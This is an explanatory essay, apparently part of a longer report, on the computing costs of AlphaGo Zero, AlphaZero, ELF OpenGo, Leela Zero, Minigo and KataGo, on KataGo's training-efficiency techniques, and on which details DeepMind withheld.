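Pascutto first guessed that one GPU would need seven years to do the work. DeepMind mentioned 64 GPUs in its paper, and 64 GPUs do about as much work in 40 days as one does in seven years. But those GPUs only trained the network, and DeepMind did not say in the paper how many chips played the games. Pascutto asked the mailing list whether he had missed a factor of 100 or more. Another member replied that DeepMind had reportedly used thousands of TPUs, which would explain the difference.

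Tian later gave a much lower figure of 15.5 years on one GPU. He did not list his inputs, but 4.9 million games of 250 moves at 0.4 seconds per move give exactly this result. The two estimates differ by a factor of 110:

| Input | Pascutto | Tian | Pascutto's figure divided by Tian's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 29 million | 4.9 million | 5.9 |
| Moves per game | 200 | 250 | 0.8 |
| Seconds per move | 9.3 | 0.4 | 23 |

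Most of the difference comes from speed, and 0.4 seconds per move was DeepMind's speed, not Facebook's. With a 20-block network, Tian and colleagues got about one move per second from a V100, so a single V100 would have needed about 39 years. Pascutto's card would have taken about 4.7 seconds per move with a network of that size. The V100 was a faster chip, and Facebook also used it more efficiently, with less precise arithmetic and up to 128 positions processed at a time, compared with eight in Pascutto's test.

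### Why playing the games costs more than training on them

A game of 200 moves takes about 320,000 network evaluations and produces 200 positions to train on. Under Pascutto's assumptions, the 40-day run needed about 9.3 trillion evaluations to play its games. Its 3.1 million training batches contained 6.3 billion positions, so the program made almost 1,500 evaluations for every position it trained on.

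Training on a position takes more work than evaluating it, because the computer also has to calculate how to adjust the weights. Even so, Pascutto's card could train on 128 positions per second. At that rate, all the training in the 40-day run would have taken about 19 months, while playing the games would have taken 1,700 years.

Pascutto's estimate leaves out the games DeepMind used to test new networks. DeepMind played 400 test games after every 1,000 batches, or about 1.24 million over the run, which would have added roughly 70 years on his card. He noted that a project could save some of this time by stopping a test once the result was clear.

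The large projects used most of their processors to play games rather than to train the network. Facebook used 2,000 GPUs to play games and eight to train. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play AlphaZero's games and either 64 or 16 newer TPUs to train it; its two papers give different figures. More training machines would not have helped Facebook much. Tian and colleagues found that training suffered when the system produced far fewer than ten new games per batch, probably because the network began to memorise the games it had.

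### How much computing the main runs used

A GPU-year is the work one GPU does in a year, and a TPU-year is the same for a TPU. The table counts only the chips used to play games.

| Run | Chips | Length | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | About 2,000 TPUs | 3 days | About 16 TPU-years | Outside estimate |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | Not published | 40 days | About 90–180 TPU-years | Estimate with one TPU per game |
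| AlphaZero, preprint | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 19 TPU-years | DeepMind's figures |
| AlphaZero, journal paper | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 TPU-years | DeepMind's figures |
| ELF OpenGo, second run | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 16 days | 88 GPU-years | Facebook's figures |

Wu gives 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero, which equals 5,000 TPUs running for three days, but neither of DeepMind's papers reports a three-day run for AlphaZero. He may have combined AlphaZero's hardware with the length of AlphaGo Zero's smaller run. His figure for ELF OpenGo, 74 GPU-years, is lower than the one in the table because he stopped counting at the version Facebook chose as final. Facebook reported that the network was already superhuman after nine days, or 49 GPU-years.

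AlphaZero's two runs ended at almost the same strength, although one used nine times as much computing as the other. Reaching a lower level also took much less computing. Silver and colleagues report in the preprint that AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours, or about 5 TPU-years, and in the journal paper that it did so after 30 hours, or about 17 TPU-years.

TPU-years and GPU-years are roughly comparable here. DeepMind (2018) said a first-generation TPU ran networks about as fast as Nvidia's Titan V, a consumer GPU. However, Tian and colleagues estimated that each of their V100 GPUs produced moves about half as fast as one of AlphaGo Zero's TPUs.

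Facebook never published how much computing it used in total for the prototype that beat the professionals. Facebook used between 300 and 2,000 GPUs to play the prototype's training games, and even 300 GPUs would do 75 GPU-years of work in three months. The prototype may therefore have needed as much computing as the second run.

### What did AlphaGo Zero cost?

DeepMind did not report how many TPUs played AlphaGo Zero's games, but outsiders have estimated it from the number of games and the time per move. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* (2017), an essay on the blog Modern Descartes, estimates about 2,000 TPUs for the three-day run, assuming 250 moves per game and one TPU per game in progress. It adds that Aja Huang of DeepMind confirmed the number. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes 211 moves and four TPUs per game, and estimates 6,380 TPUs.

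AlphaZero's figures support one TPU per game. In the preprint, AlphaZero took 0.2 seconds per move to run 800 simulations, the same speed as AlphaGo Zero, and 5,000 TPUs played 21 million games in 34 hours. That allows about 146 moves per game with one TPU on each game, but only 36 with four, far too few for a typical game of Go. If DeepMind ran AlphaGo Zero's self-play in a similar way, 2,000 TPUs is the better estimate.

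The best-known price estimates depend on how many TPUs each game used. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* multiplies its number of TPUs by Google's rental price in March 2018, $6.50 per TPU-hour, to get about $3 million for the three-day run and $35 million for the 40-day run. With one TPU per game, these fall to about $750,000 and $9 million. The 40-day estimate also assumes that the 40-block network took twice as long per move. DeepMind gave only one self-play speed, 0.4 seconds per move, and if the larger network matched it, the $9 million falls to about $4.4 million. Pascutto mentioned a figure of $25 million from Hassabis, but did not say where Hassabis gave it or what it covered.

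The estimates based on rental prices describe what an outsider would have paid, but DeepMind belonged to Google, which made the chips. The research group Epoch AI points out in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* that Google might pay less per hour for a TPU than its customers do, though it also had to pay to develop several generations of the chip.

Computing can be measured in arithmetic operations instead of price. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first AI models trained with more than 10²³ operations, over ten times as many as any earlier model. A calculation based on the design of the 40-block network gives a similar result. Its blocks contain 80 layers, each of which performs about 213 million multiplications (361 × 9 × 256 × 256) and as many additions. One evaluation therefore takes about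 34 billion operations, and 9.3 trillion evaluations take about 3 × 10²³.

Few research groups had trained systems on this scale. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, noted that the largest experiments had been doubling in size every three and a half months. By 2017, a university group that could have repeated the leading experiment of 2012 had little chance of repeating the latest one.

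### Who could get the hardware?

Facebook could use 2,000 V100s for Go in the first half of 2018, and Tencent had its own cloud computing service. These companies could have started a large training run soon after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared. The cost of computing does not explain why Facebook waited until early 2018 to begin ELF OpenGo.

Smaller groups could rent TPUs from Google by March 2018, five months after the paper, but few could afford enough of them. Minigo's ten days on 800 TPUs would have cost about $1.25 million at $6.50 an hour for each TPU. Tian and colleagues called this amount of computing unattainable for most researchers.

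However, the chips for rent were probably much faster than the first-generation TPUs that played AlphaZero's games. Tian and colleagues cite benchmark results from December 2018 in which one TPU did about as much work as eight V100s. At that ratio, ELF OpenGo's 74 GPU-years would have cost roughly $500,000 on rented TPUs. The benchmark tested image recognition, so the saving at Go may have been different.

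Some developers with ordinary hardware lowered their aims. One who replied to Pascutto was writing a commercial program and had two GPUs. He planned to start with human games, train for about six months, and stop at 7 dan amateur. He also thought improvements to the network could make it five to ten times as fast.

### Comparing ELF OpenGo with Leela Zero

Comparing ELF OpenGo with Leela Zero is the best test of how much computing mattered. Both followed the AlphaGo Zero paper. Leela Zero started a few months earlier, but ELF OpenGo was about 700 Elo points stronger by late April 2018.

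Facebook had far more computing power than Leela Zero's volunteers. With a 20-block network, a V100 made moves between four and five times as fast as Pascutto's card, so Facebook's 2,000 GPUs were as fast as about 9,300 of his cards. About 500 volunteers connected to Leela Zero each day. If each had run one such card all day, Facebook would still have been almost 20 times as fast with all its GPUs, and about three times as fast with 300, the fewest it used. The real advantage was probably larger, since many volunteers must have had slower cards or switched them off for part of the day.

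But the projects also differed in other ways that could have made ELF OpenGo stronger:

- Facebook started after the AlphaZero paper and could copy its faster method, which was worth as much to it as five times the hardware. Leela Zero kept AlphaGo Zero's test games.
- Tian's team already had a Go program and a system for training game-playing programs, which it extended to run on many machines.
- Bugs slowed Leela Zero's learning over its first 800,000 games.
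- ELF OpenGo had a larger network in their match. Leela Zero's was smaller mainly because the volunteers had less computing power, so this difference is partly an effect of the hardware.

Wu estimated how much computation Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had each spent on self-play, based on network size and the number of evaluations, and compared it with the strength of their networks. Leela Zero appeared to get more strength from the same amount of computation. If that was already true in April 2018, Leela Zero was behind because it had done less computing, not because its developers had made poorer use of it.

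Wu points out several weaknesses in the comparison. Comparing the programs at equal numbers of simulations favours Leela Zero's larger late networks, and he did not count the computing used to produce the Facebook games that Leela Zero trained on. Leela Zero's own games arrived over years instead of two weeks, so delays between playing a game and training on it hurt it less. Computing power was probably the largest cause of the gap in April 2018, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it caused.

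Hardware alone was not enough, however. Minigo's v9 run used more than 20 TPU-years, more than the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, but fell short of Leela Zero.

### Cheaper ways to build a strong program

Fine Art is the main evidence against computing cost as a general explanation. It reached the level of the best professionals by following the method in the 2016 paper, which needed far less computing. DeepMind's training for that paper took about a month on 50 GPUs, or roughly 4 GPU-years.

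The 2016 method took little computing because the policy network could play a game without search. As Wu notes, these games were still good enough to train a decent value network. At one evaluation per move instead of 1,600, Pascutto's card could have played 29 million games in about 13 months, even with the 40-block network. The much smaller 2016 network would have needed less time. Human games also took no computing to generate, and they gave the policy network a strong start.

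A company of Tencent's size could easily afford 4 GPU-years. Fine Art didn't start beating champions consistently until 11 months after AlphaGo Lee's match, so most of that delay must have had other causes. Its later progress may have taken much more computing. Tencent never published Fine Art's training budget, but AlphaGo Master, which also started from human games, needed more than 10²³ operations.

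Groups that wanted to train without human games could also reduce the computation required. When Pascutto posted his estimate, Álvaro Begué suggested using 20 blocks with 128 filters, which would reduce the work by a factor of eight. Pascutto added that 400 simulations per move might be enough, which would reduce it by another factor of four. Together, these changes would have lowered the estimate from 1,700 years to 53, or about eight months with 80 volunteers, the most Pascutto hoped for. He also expected a smaller network to learn faster.

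A smaller network with a shorter search would save computation but finish weaker than AlphaGo Zero, and Pascutto wondered how large the Elo loss would be. Later work showed that much of the original computation was unnecessary, even for a full-strength program. KataGo passed ELF OpenGo's final network in 2019 after about 1.4 GPU-years of training.

### Failed runs and experiments

These budgets each cover one successful run, but a group normally has to pay for several others first. DeepMind, for example, paid for a preliminary run to tune AlphaGo Zero's search, and Silver and colleagues did not report its cost. Epoch AI's estimates of training prices also cover only the final run.

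Facebook's experience gives some idea of the extra computing required. Tian and colleagues extended their second run from 1.5 million to 2 million batches, with smaller adjustments to the network's weights, but the network barely improved. At the run's earlier pace, the extra training would have used about 29 GPU-years. They also once mistakenly gave the policy part of the loss 1/362 of its proper weight, and the program reached about amateur dan level before it almost stopped improving. A mistake like this wastes a lot of computing because the program still learns at first, so developers may not notice for days that something is wrong.

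Some experiments needed much less computing. DeepMind reused old games to compare network designs, and Facebook compared training methods on very small networks. But small experiments can mislead, as Minigo's developers found on the 9×9 board.

Researchers have since begun to measure the computing used to develop methods separately from the computing used in final runs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing used to develop 36 techniques found in two large language models. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AlphaGo, so DeepMind's total spending on the project remains unknown.

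More hardware also made it easier to recover from mistakes. Facebook could discard its prototype and train a new network in 16 days. Leela Zero's volunteers needed years to play as many games, so they kept building on their early networks instead of starting again.

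## How did KataGo make training about fifty times cheaper?

In June 2019 KataGo became stronger than the final network of Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on at most 28 V100 GPUs. That is about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with the 74 that Wu counted for ELF OpenGo. Like AlphaZero, KataGo started from random moves and used no human games. It kept AlphaZero's basic training cycle but used a much shorter search for most moves and learned more from each game.

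### From a spare-time project to a 19-day run

Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, announced KataGo on the company's blog in early 2019. He said he had started it about a year before as a personal project, prompted by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. At first he mostly trained networks on professional games, which takes little computing. Several of KataGo's main improvements came directly from those experiments, according to KataGo's history of its runs. Other ideas needed self-play to test, and Jane Street supported the larger runs.

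The first serious run lasted seven days in February 2019, used up to 35 V100 GPUs and reached barely superhuman strength at best. Wu estimated at the time that, with his techniques, reaching the level of a strong professional took about a fifth as much computation as it had for Leela Zero. He then fixed some major bugs and chose better settings. The second run, in May and June, overtook the first in about three and a half days with fewer GPUs.

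KataGo began with a small network and moved to larger ones, as Leela Zero had done. While one network played the games, the next larger one trained on them, and it took over once its average error was as low as the smaller network's.

| Network | Used until | Games played by then | Strength with 1,600 simulations | Elo compared with ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, 96 filters | Day 0.75 | 0.4 million | Strong or top amateur | −1,276 |
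| 10 blocks, 128 filters | Day 1.75 | 1.0 million | Strong professional | −850 |
| 15 blocks, 192 filters | Day 7.5 | 2.5 million | Superhuman | −329 |
| 20 blocks, 256 filters | Day 19 | 4.2 million | Superhuman | +76 |

The smallest network took 1/24 as much computation per position as the largest, by Wu's rule for estimating it. KataGo used about 20 GPUs in the first two days, so it reached professional strength with the equivalent of around five weeks of work on a single V100.

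### What Wu changed

The value and policy parts of an AlphaZero network learn best from different kinds of games. The value part gets only one result per game, so it benefits from many games, even if the moves are slightly worse. The policy part learns from the search, and a short search usually stays too close to the network's own probabilities to teach it much. Informal tests by Henrik Forsten, posted on Leela Zero's project page, had suggested that the policy needs nearly the 800 simulations AlphaZero used.

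Wu called his solution playout cap randomization, using "playout" to mean a simulation. KataGo gives a random quarter of the moves a full search, with 600 simulations at first and 1,000 after two days. The other moves get a fast search, with 100 simulations at first and 200 later. Only positions with a full search become training data.

Running 1,000 simulations for every move of a 200-move game would take 200,000 simulations. KataGo would run 1,000 for 50 of the moves and 200 for each of the other 150, a total of 80,000, so it can play 2.5 games with the same computing. The value part then learns from 2.5 times as many results, while the policy part gets 125 search targets instead of 200.

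The second technique concerns the random noise in AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities. Wu noticed that a good move suggested by this noise could get a poor first evaluation, after which the search never returned to it. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of simulations on each move it has tried from the current position:

minimum = √(2 × P × total simulations so far)

P is the move's probability, including the added noise. If P is 1% and the search has run 1,000 simulations, the minimum is √20, or about 4.5. The minimum grows more slowly than the total number of simulations, so bad moves take up a shrinking share of the search.

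Most moves suggested by noise are bad, however, and a network trained on the visit counts learns to give them some probability. KataGo therefore subtracts the forced visits before training, except where the search results justified them, a step Wu called policy target pruning. This lets the program explore widely without training the network to assign probability to poor moves.

Global pooling lets the network use information from the whole board without passing it through many layers. In two or three of KataGo's residual blocks, an extra step calculates the average and maximum values of certain features across the board and passes these to every point. This helps with ko fights, where a player who may not recapture at once makes a threat elsewhere first, so the right local move can depend on stones far away. It may also help the network play simply when ahead and look for complications when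 behind, as strong human players do.

KataGo also learns to predict the opponent's reply to each move, so that the network learns more from the same positions. This prediction has only 15% of the weight of the main move prediction in training, and the program never uses it in play. Facebook's Darkforest had already used the idea when learning from human games.

Similarly, KataGo predicts the final score and which player will own each point at the end. Suppose a player loses because the network misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership of each point does, so the network should need fewer games to correct it. Wu suggested more generally that when a result depends on several smaller outcomes, training a network to predict those outcomes is likely to help.

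These predictions require finished games, so KataGo does not resign during self-play. When one side's chance of winning stays below 5% for five turns, the program shortens its searches and records fewer positions. Finishing the game then takes only slightly more computation than resigning.

The last change gave the network some Go knowledge as input. It receives the number of liberties (adjacent empty points) of small groups, the stones that a ladder can capture, and the areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing. Two small rules also shorten the end of the game.

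### How much each change was worth

To measure the effect of these changes, Wu ran ablations, training versions of KataGo for about two days with one technique removed at a time. The full version had a rating of 1,329 at that point, on a scale used only for this comparison. The factor in the table is the amount of training the reduced version needed to reach its final rating, divided by the amount the full version needed to reach that same rating.

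| Technique removed | Elo points lost | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Prediction of ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | 161 | 1.55 |

The factors multiply to about 9.1. The first four techniques, which could apply to many games, account for a factor of 3.6, and the last two for 2.6. Even the general techniques may not carry over fully, though. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training on limited hardware that took KataGo as its closest model, tested its own search and training schedules because chess and Go may need to divide computing differently between finishing games and searching positions.

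Wu also found that playout cap randomization beat fixed searches of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 simulations. This rules out the simpler explanation that AlphaZero's searches were just too long.

A factor of 9 is still well short of 50. Wu thought the short tests underestimated the techniques, because several were becoming more useful as training went on. Global pooling, for example, made little difference early in the run. For this to explain the whole factor of 50, the average technique would have to contribute a factor of 1.92 instead of 1.44.

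Multiplying the factors also assumes that the techniques work independently. If two of them solve the same problem, removing either one does little harm but removing both may do a lot, so the product understates their combined effect. The product is too high if one technique works only in combination with another. Wu did not report a version with all six removed, which would have measured the combined effect directly.

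Ordinary improvements to the program probably explain part of the gap too. The February run used up to 245 GPU-days, and the second run surpassed it in fewer than 98. Bug fixes, better settings and small optimizations may therefore have cut the compute needed by more than half, a larger reduction than from any single technique in the table. The ablations didn't remove these improvements or the gradual growth of the network. Wu mentioned differences in infrastructure as another likely cause, but he didn't have the thousands of GPUs needed to repeat Facebook's run and check.

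### Fifty times cheaper than what?

KataGo's final network was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo's. Wu ran three matches of 400 games between them, with both programs on a single V100:

| Conditions | KataGo's wins | Estimated Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 simulations per move each | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds per move each | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds per move each | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

The ranges are two standard deviations either way, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three results. ELF OpenGo ran about 16,000 simulations per move in the timed matches, so KataGo's lead did not depend on a short search. Both networks had 20 blocks and 256 filters, so the matches are a fair comparison of how well each had learned.

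Wu compared the computation used in training with a rough measure that does not depend on the type of GPU. He multiplied the number of positions each network evaluated during self-play by the computation needed for one evaluation under his rule. He could count KataGo's evaluations, but he had to estimate ELF OpenGo's from the average length of Facebook's published games and 1,600 simulations per move. He then subtracted 20% from that estimate for positions the program would not have had to evaluate again. By this measure, KataGo was about 50 times as efficient as ELF OpenGo. Dividing ELF OpenGo's 74 GPU-years by KataGo's 1.4 gives almost the same ratio, 53.

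Much of the saving in computation came from playing fewer games and running shorter searches. According to the published totals, KataGo played 4.2 million games, compared with about 20 million for ELF OpenGo. Its searches averaged about 400 simulations per move for most of the run, a quarter of ELF OpenGo's. Together, these two differences account for a factor of between 15 and 20. KataGo also played about half its games on boards smaller than 19×19, where games are shorter, and used smaller networks for the first week.

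Wu estimated that training KataGo took at most a tenth of the computation used for Leela Zero. He considered this conservative because his comparison favoured Leela Zero. But the figure for Leela Zero's computation is very approximate, because some of its early records were no longer online.

The factor of 50 therefore partly reflects how much computing Facebook's run needed. The reduction in computing looks smaller compared with DeepMind's three-day AlphaGo Zero run, which produced a version arguably comparable to Facebook's final network and took an estimated 16 TPU-years. This is about 11 times KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years, or 23 times if one of DeepMind's TPUs did the work of two V100s. These figures are less certain than the direct comparison with ELF OpenGo.

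### What KataGo owed to earlier projects

A program could learn superhuman Go from scratch with far less computation than DeepMind and Facebook had used. The particular method therefore accounted for much of the computation in 2017, and a group with better techniques would have needed less hardware. But Wu found those techniques with help that nobody had in October 2017.

DeepMind had already shown that self-play worked and had published the basic training cycle. Leela Zero provided a way to estimate the value of moves the search had not yet tried, the detail that had held Minigo back. The developers of the Go program CGI had shown that predicting ownership and score helped a network trained on human games. Wu also had strong opponents to test against in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, whose networks anyone could download, and he measured KataGo's progress in about 21,000 games involving them.

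Some of the savings were available earlier. In 2016, Darkforest's developers had published their work on predicting future moves, and Go programs had long used inputs such as liberties and ladders. In Wu's tests, predicting the opponent's reply and adding Go-specific inputs together roughly halved the computation needed for training. Training would still have been very expensive for a group that used both in 2017.

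Developing KataGo's techniques took computing beyond the final run. Wu's paper reports ten shorter runs, five that each left out one technique and five that used a fixed number of simulations. If each used about 20 GPUs for two days, together they took roughly 1.1 GPU-years, almost as much as the 19-day final run. Wu could run only a limited number of tests and mostly guessed how much weight to give the extra predictions. Reaching the same levels in every test with AlphaZero's original method would have taken several times as much computing.

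### KataGo since 2019

Cheaper training made unusual experiments possible. Later in 2019 Wu trained KataGo for a week on a single Go problem from 1713, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, which many consider the hardest ever composed. Earlier programs almost completely misjudged its huge fights and strange shapes. About 70% of the training games started from positions in the problem. The best known human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo found new moves and its analysis had White winning by 1 or 2, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. Wu suspected that self-play programs explored some kinds of position too little, years before researchers trained adversaries to exploit KataGo's blind spots.

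A third major run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020, with 157 days of training. It surpassed the 19-day run after only 12 to 14 days because Wu had improved the method again, making it 1.5 to 2 times as efficient, according to KataGo's history. The run began with 28 GPUs and later used about 46, for a total of around 18 GPU-years.

After the extra training, the final 40-block network was rated about 1,000 Elo points above the best network of the 19-day run, and the final 20-block network about 740 points above it. Both comparisons used equal numbers of simulations, but ratings within one family of programs tend to exaggerate differences. Progress had almost stopped by day 117, but in the last two weeks Wu reduced the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the 40-block network gained more than 200 points.

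Volunteers took over the self-play in November 2020. By mid-November 2026, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million games, about a tenth of them from one contributor, yaoge123, and the project had produced 958 networks. Only 62 people took part in the latest week, but they played more than 400,000 games. In August 2026, KataGo began using transformers for self-play, after its developers found them stronger and more efficient than its older networks. Its strongest confidently rated network in November was a transformer, although the developers thought training problems were still holding the transformers back.

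The project does not publish its total use of computing, but the 2019 run allows a rough estimate. In its last 11.5 days, 24 GPUs played 1.7 million games, or about 6,200 per GPU per day. At that rate, 106 million games would take 47 GPU-years. Many later networks are much slower to run, so the true figure is probably above 100 V100 GPU-years, more than Facebook used for ELF OpenGo's second run. Wu's methods greatly reduced the computing needed to reach ELF OpenGo's level, and the project used far more to go beyond it.

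### What a strong program costs now

A single GPU is enough to train a Go program to a good amateur level. In 2023 the developer of p3achygo, a program based on AlphaZero, reported that it had reached 5 to 6 dan after 500,000 games, which took about a week on one A100, the Nvidia GPU that succeeded the V100.

Removing search from training has not yet been shown to reduce the total compute needed. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a network, QZero, on seven consumer GPUs for five months, or almost 3 GPU-years. QZero estimates the value of every possible move directly and learns from its own estimates of the next position. Self-play without search takes so little compute that one GPU played the games while the other six trained the network, the opposite of how DeepMind and Facebook divided their hardware. QZero reached 5 dan on an online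 server. Liu and Wang call this comparable to AlphaGo, by which they mean AlphaGo's policy network playing without search. They put QZero's rating at 2,000 to 2,100, far below the 3,600 to 3,800 of top professionals.

An individual can now afford to train a superhuman Go program. KataGo's 19-day run took about 12,300 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $12,000 at an assumed $1 per GPU-hour. The three-day AlphaGo Zero run would have cost an outsider about $750,000 in 2018. Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that building a strong Go program now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing, and he gave much of the credit to AI models that write code.

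Jang published the code for such a program in *AutoGo* and reported that its best network won 77% of its games against a KataGo network released in April 2026. That implies a lead of about 210 Elo points, though the result may depend on how much each side searched. Jang used a small group of rented GPU machines and had Anthropic's Claude run the experiments, so the project also needed much less human work than DeepMind's.

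However, a few thousand dollars may not be enough to train a Go program from scratch. Jang advises developers to start with human games or games played by an existing open-source program. A developer who starts with KataGo's games benefits from its years of training without paying for them.

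## What did DeepMind leave unpublished, and did it matter?

DeepMind published the ideas behind its Go programs and most of the settings, but never released AlphaGo's code or trained weights. The missing settings probably delayed an experienced group with enough hardware by weeks rather than months. Withholding the weights mattered more, because every rival had to repeat the training to get a program of the same strength. It is harder to tell how much DeepMind set rivals back by publishing ideas late, but it said nothing about AlphaGo Master's method for nine months, which allows a rough comparison.

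### Four things a developer can withhold

| Kind of knowledge | What a rival must do without it | What DeepMind released |
|---|---|---|
| The idea: the program's design and training method | Find an equivalent | January 2016 for AlphaGo Fan; October 2017 for AlphaGo Lee's changes, Master and AlphaGo Zero; December 2017 for AlphaZero |
| The exact settings | Guess values or test them | Most of them, in the same papers |
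| The code and engineering | Write and debug its own system | None of AlphaGo's code; much later, a new implementation of AlphaZero |
| The weights | Repeat the training | None |

In the October 2017 Q&A, Silver said that AlphaGo's code was too intricate to release. One reader guessed that it also relied on many of Google's internal software libraries, in which case outsiders would have had trouble running it.

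DeepMind's code alone would not have helped groups that lacked the hardware to train a network. Facebook (2019) acknowledged when it released its second network that most researchers could not reproduce the result even with the open code, because training took too much computing.

Publishing the weights would have removed that cost. Another reader of the Q&A pointed out that Go programmers found DeepMind's algorithm easy enough to write but could not match the amount of training. Julian Schrittwieser of DeepMind replied that the algorithm was still more important, because AlphaGo Zero trained so much more efficiently than its predecessor. Both points can be true, since a better algorithm reduces the amount of training needed, but anyone with a copy of the weights can skip training altogether. In May 2018, for example, Leela Zero's users could download Facebook's much stronger network and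 run it straight away.

Tanksley and Wunsch estimated that releasing the code and weights would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. They also saw an advantage in the secrecy, because groups that rebuilt the system from a description confirmed that the method worked, which they could not have done by running DeepMind's own program.

### The missing settings

The AlphaGo Zero paper gave many of its settings, and a textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), reprints some of them. Facebook's team listed the details it could not find or could not interpret with certainty:

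| Detail | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant, c_puct | Missing or unclear | Missing or unclear | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss | Missing or unclear | Missing or unclear | 1 |
| Recent games kept for training | 500,000 | Missing or unclear | 500,000 |
| Chips used for self-play | Missing or unclear | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |

Tian and colleagues tested exploration constants of 0.5, 1.5 and 5, and found that 1.5 worked best. Because the other two values were so far from 1.5, the test shows only that a group needed roughly the right number, not how much a smaller error would have hurt performance.

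Virtual loss matters when a program runs several simulations at once. Without it, they would tend to crowd into the same line of play. The program therefore counts a temporary loss for each move that a simulation is exploring, which makes the others more likely to look elsewhere. Tian and colleagues played versions of their prototype with different values against the version with a value of 1:

| Virtual loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
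|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a value of 1 | 22% | 37% | 49% | 32% | 36% | 30% |

The worst value weakened the program by about 220 Elo points. But a value of 1 was the obvious first guess, because it means each simulation temporarily counts as one lost game. A group that guessed badly could also change the setting in the finished program without retraining the network.

Facebook used AlphaGo Zero's figure for the number of stored games. After the first 30 moves, AlphaGo Zero always played the move with the most visits, but the paper left it unclear whether the network should then learn only that move or the visit counts for all moves. Facebook used the visit counts throughout the game.

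DeepMind later published evidence of how much good settings mattered. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company tuned the program's search. At first the team tested one setting at a time, playing 1,000 games for each value. Each value took almost seven hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. The team then switched to a statistical method that used earlier results to choose the next combination of settings to test, and needed only 50 games for each.

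This tuning added 94 and 103 Elo points in two rounds of design before the Lee Sedol match. It helped the fast versions that generated training games even more, adding between 129 and 300 points in four important ones. Those gains could compound, because better games train a better network. The best values were very different from the ones the team had chosen by hand. Some settings depended on each other so strongly that adjusting them one at a time, or even in pairs, could not find the best combination.

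A rival that tested a few values by hand, as Facebook did, could therefore have missed 100 points or more. That loss was small compared with the gaps between programs. ELF OpenGo gained about 200 points with each doubling of simulations. At that rate, running about 40% more simulations per move would have made up for 100 points.

DeepMind's exact settings might not have suited a rival's hardware anyway. Chen and colleagues found that the best settings changed when AlphaGo moved from GPUs to TPUs. Tuning also eventually led the team to drop rollouts from AlphaGo Zero, because it kept giving more weight to the value network and less to rollouts. Rivals learned of that decision from the October 2017 paper, without having to run the experiments behind it.

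### Problems the papers did not prepare rivals for

Facebook had its worst problems in parts of the system that the papers described only briefly. One was batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales the signals in each layer to a common average and spread. A network measures the average and spread on the current batch of positions during training, but uses stored running averages during play. Tian and colleagues found that the stored averages lagged behind the changing weights and made the network play worse. They fixed this by running the network on 50 batches after every 1,000 training steps and storing fresh averages. They also added this option to PyTorch, the widely used open-source neural network library.

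Mistakes of this kind are hard to notice because the program keeps learning despite them. Tian said in his talk that training still worked to some extent with the wrong averages. When the positions in a batch were too similar, training still worked about a third of the time.

Early resignations caused trouble for Facebook even though DeepMind had described a safeguard. AlphaGo Zero played 10% of its games to the end so that DeepMind could check that it could have won fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned. Facebook used the same 5% limit, but its system adjusted too slowly to stop Black from resigning early, which skewed its stored games. Keeping a large number of past games helped, according to Tian. Facebook also waited for at least 10,000 games before training, because the network otherwise memorised the first few.

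Tian and colleagues had to make sure that their system did not count too many short test games, which could make the results misleading. This would happen if a server requested 1,000 games and counted the first 400 to finish.

Facebook's largest single gain came from switching to AlphaZero's continuous updating. The switch made self-play over five times as fast and increased the number of games per training batch by about half, so the network was less likely to memorise them. Secrecy does not explain why Facebook didn't use this method from the start. DeepMind had described it in the AlphaZero preprint before Facebook's project began, and had already said in the AlphaGo Zero paper that self-play, training and testing ran in parallel.

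Minigo's developers had a similar amount of engineering to do. According to their slides on *Minigo*, they first made the program work on one machine, then made it run on any machine, then spread it over many, and then made it fast. They set up self-play as a single queue of up to 20,000 parallel jobs. An ordinary processor ran 7.7 simulations per second, so a move with 1,600 simulations took three and a half minutes. A GPU ran 250 per second and took 6.4 seconds per move, still 16 times as long as AlphaGo Zero needed.

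The Minigo team also needed to detect problems, so by default its software kept 5% of the self-play games out of training, according to Minigo's project page. If the network's error fell on the training games but not on the held-out ones, the network was memorising the training games. The project's paper, *Minigo*, says the team needed such monitoring to understand how the settings affected one another.

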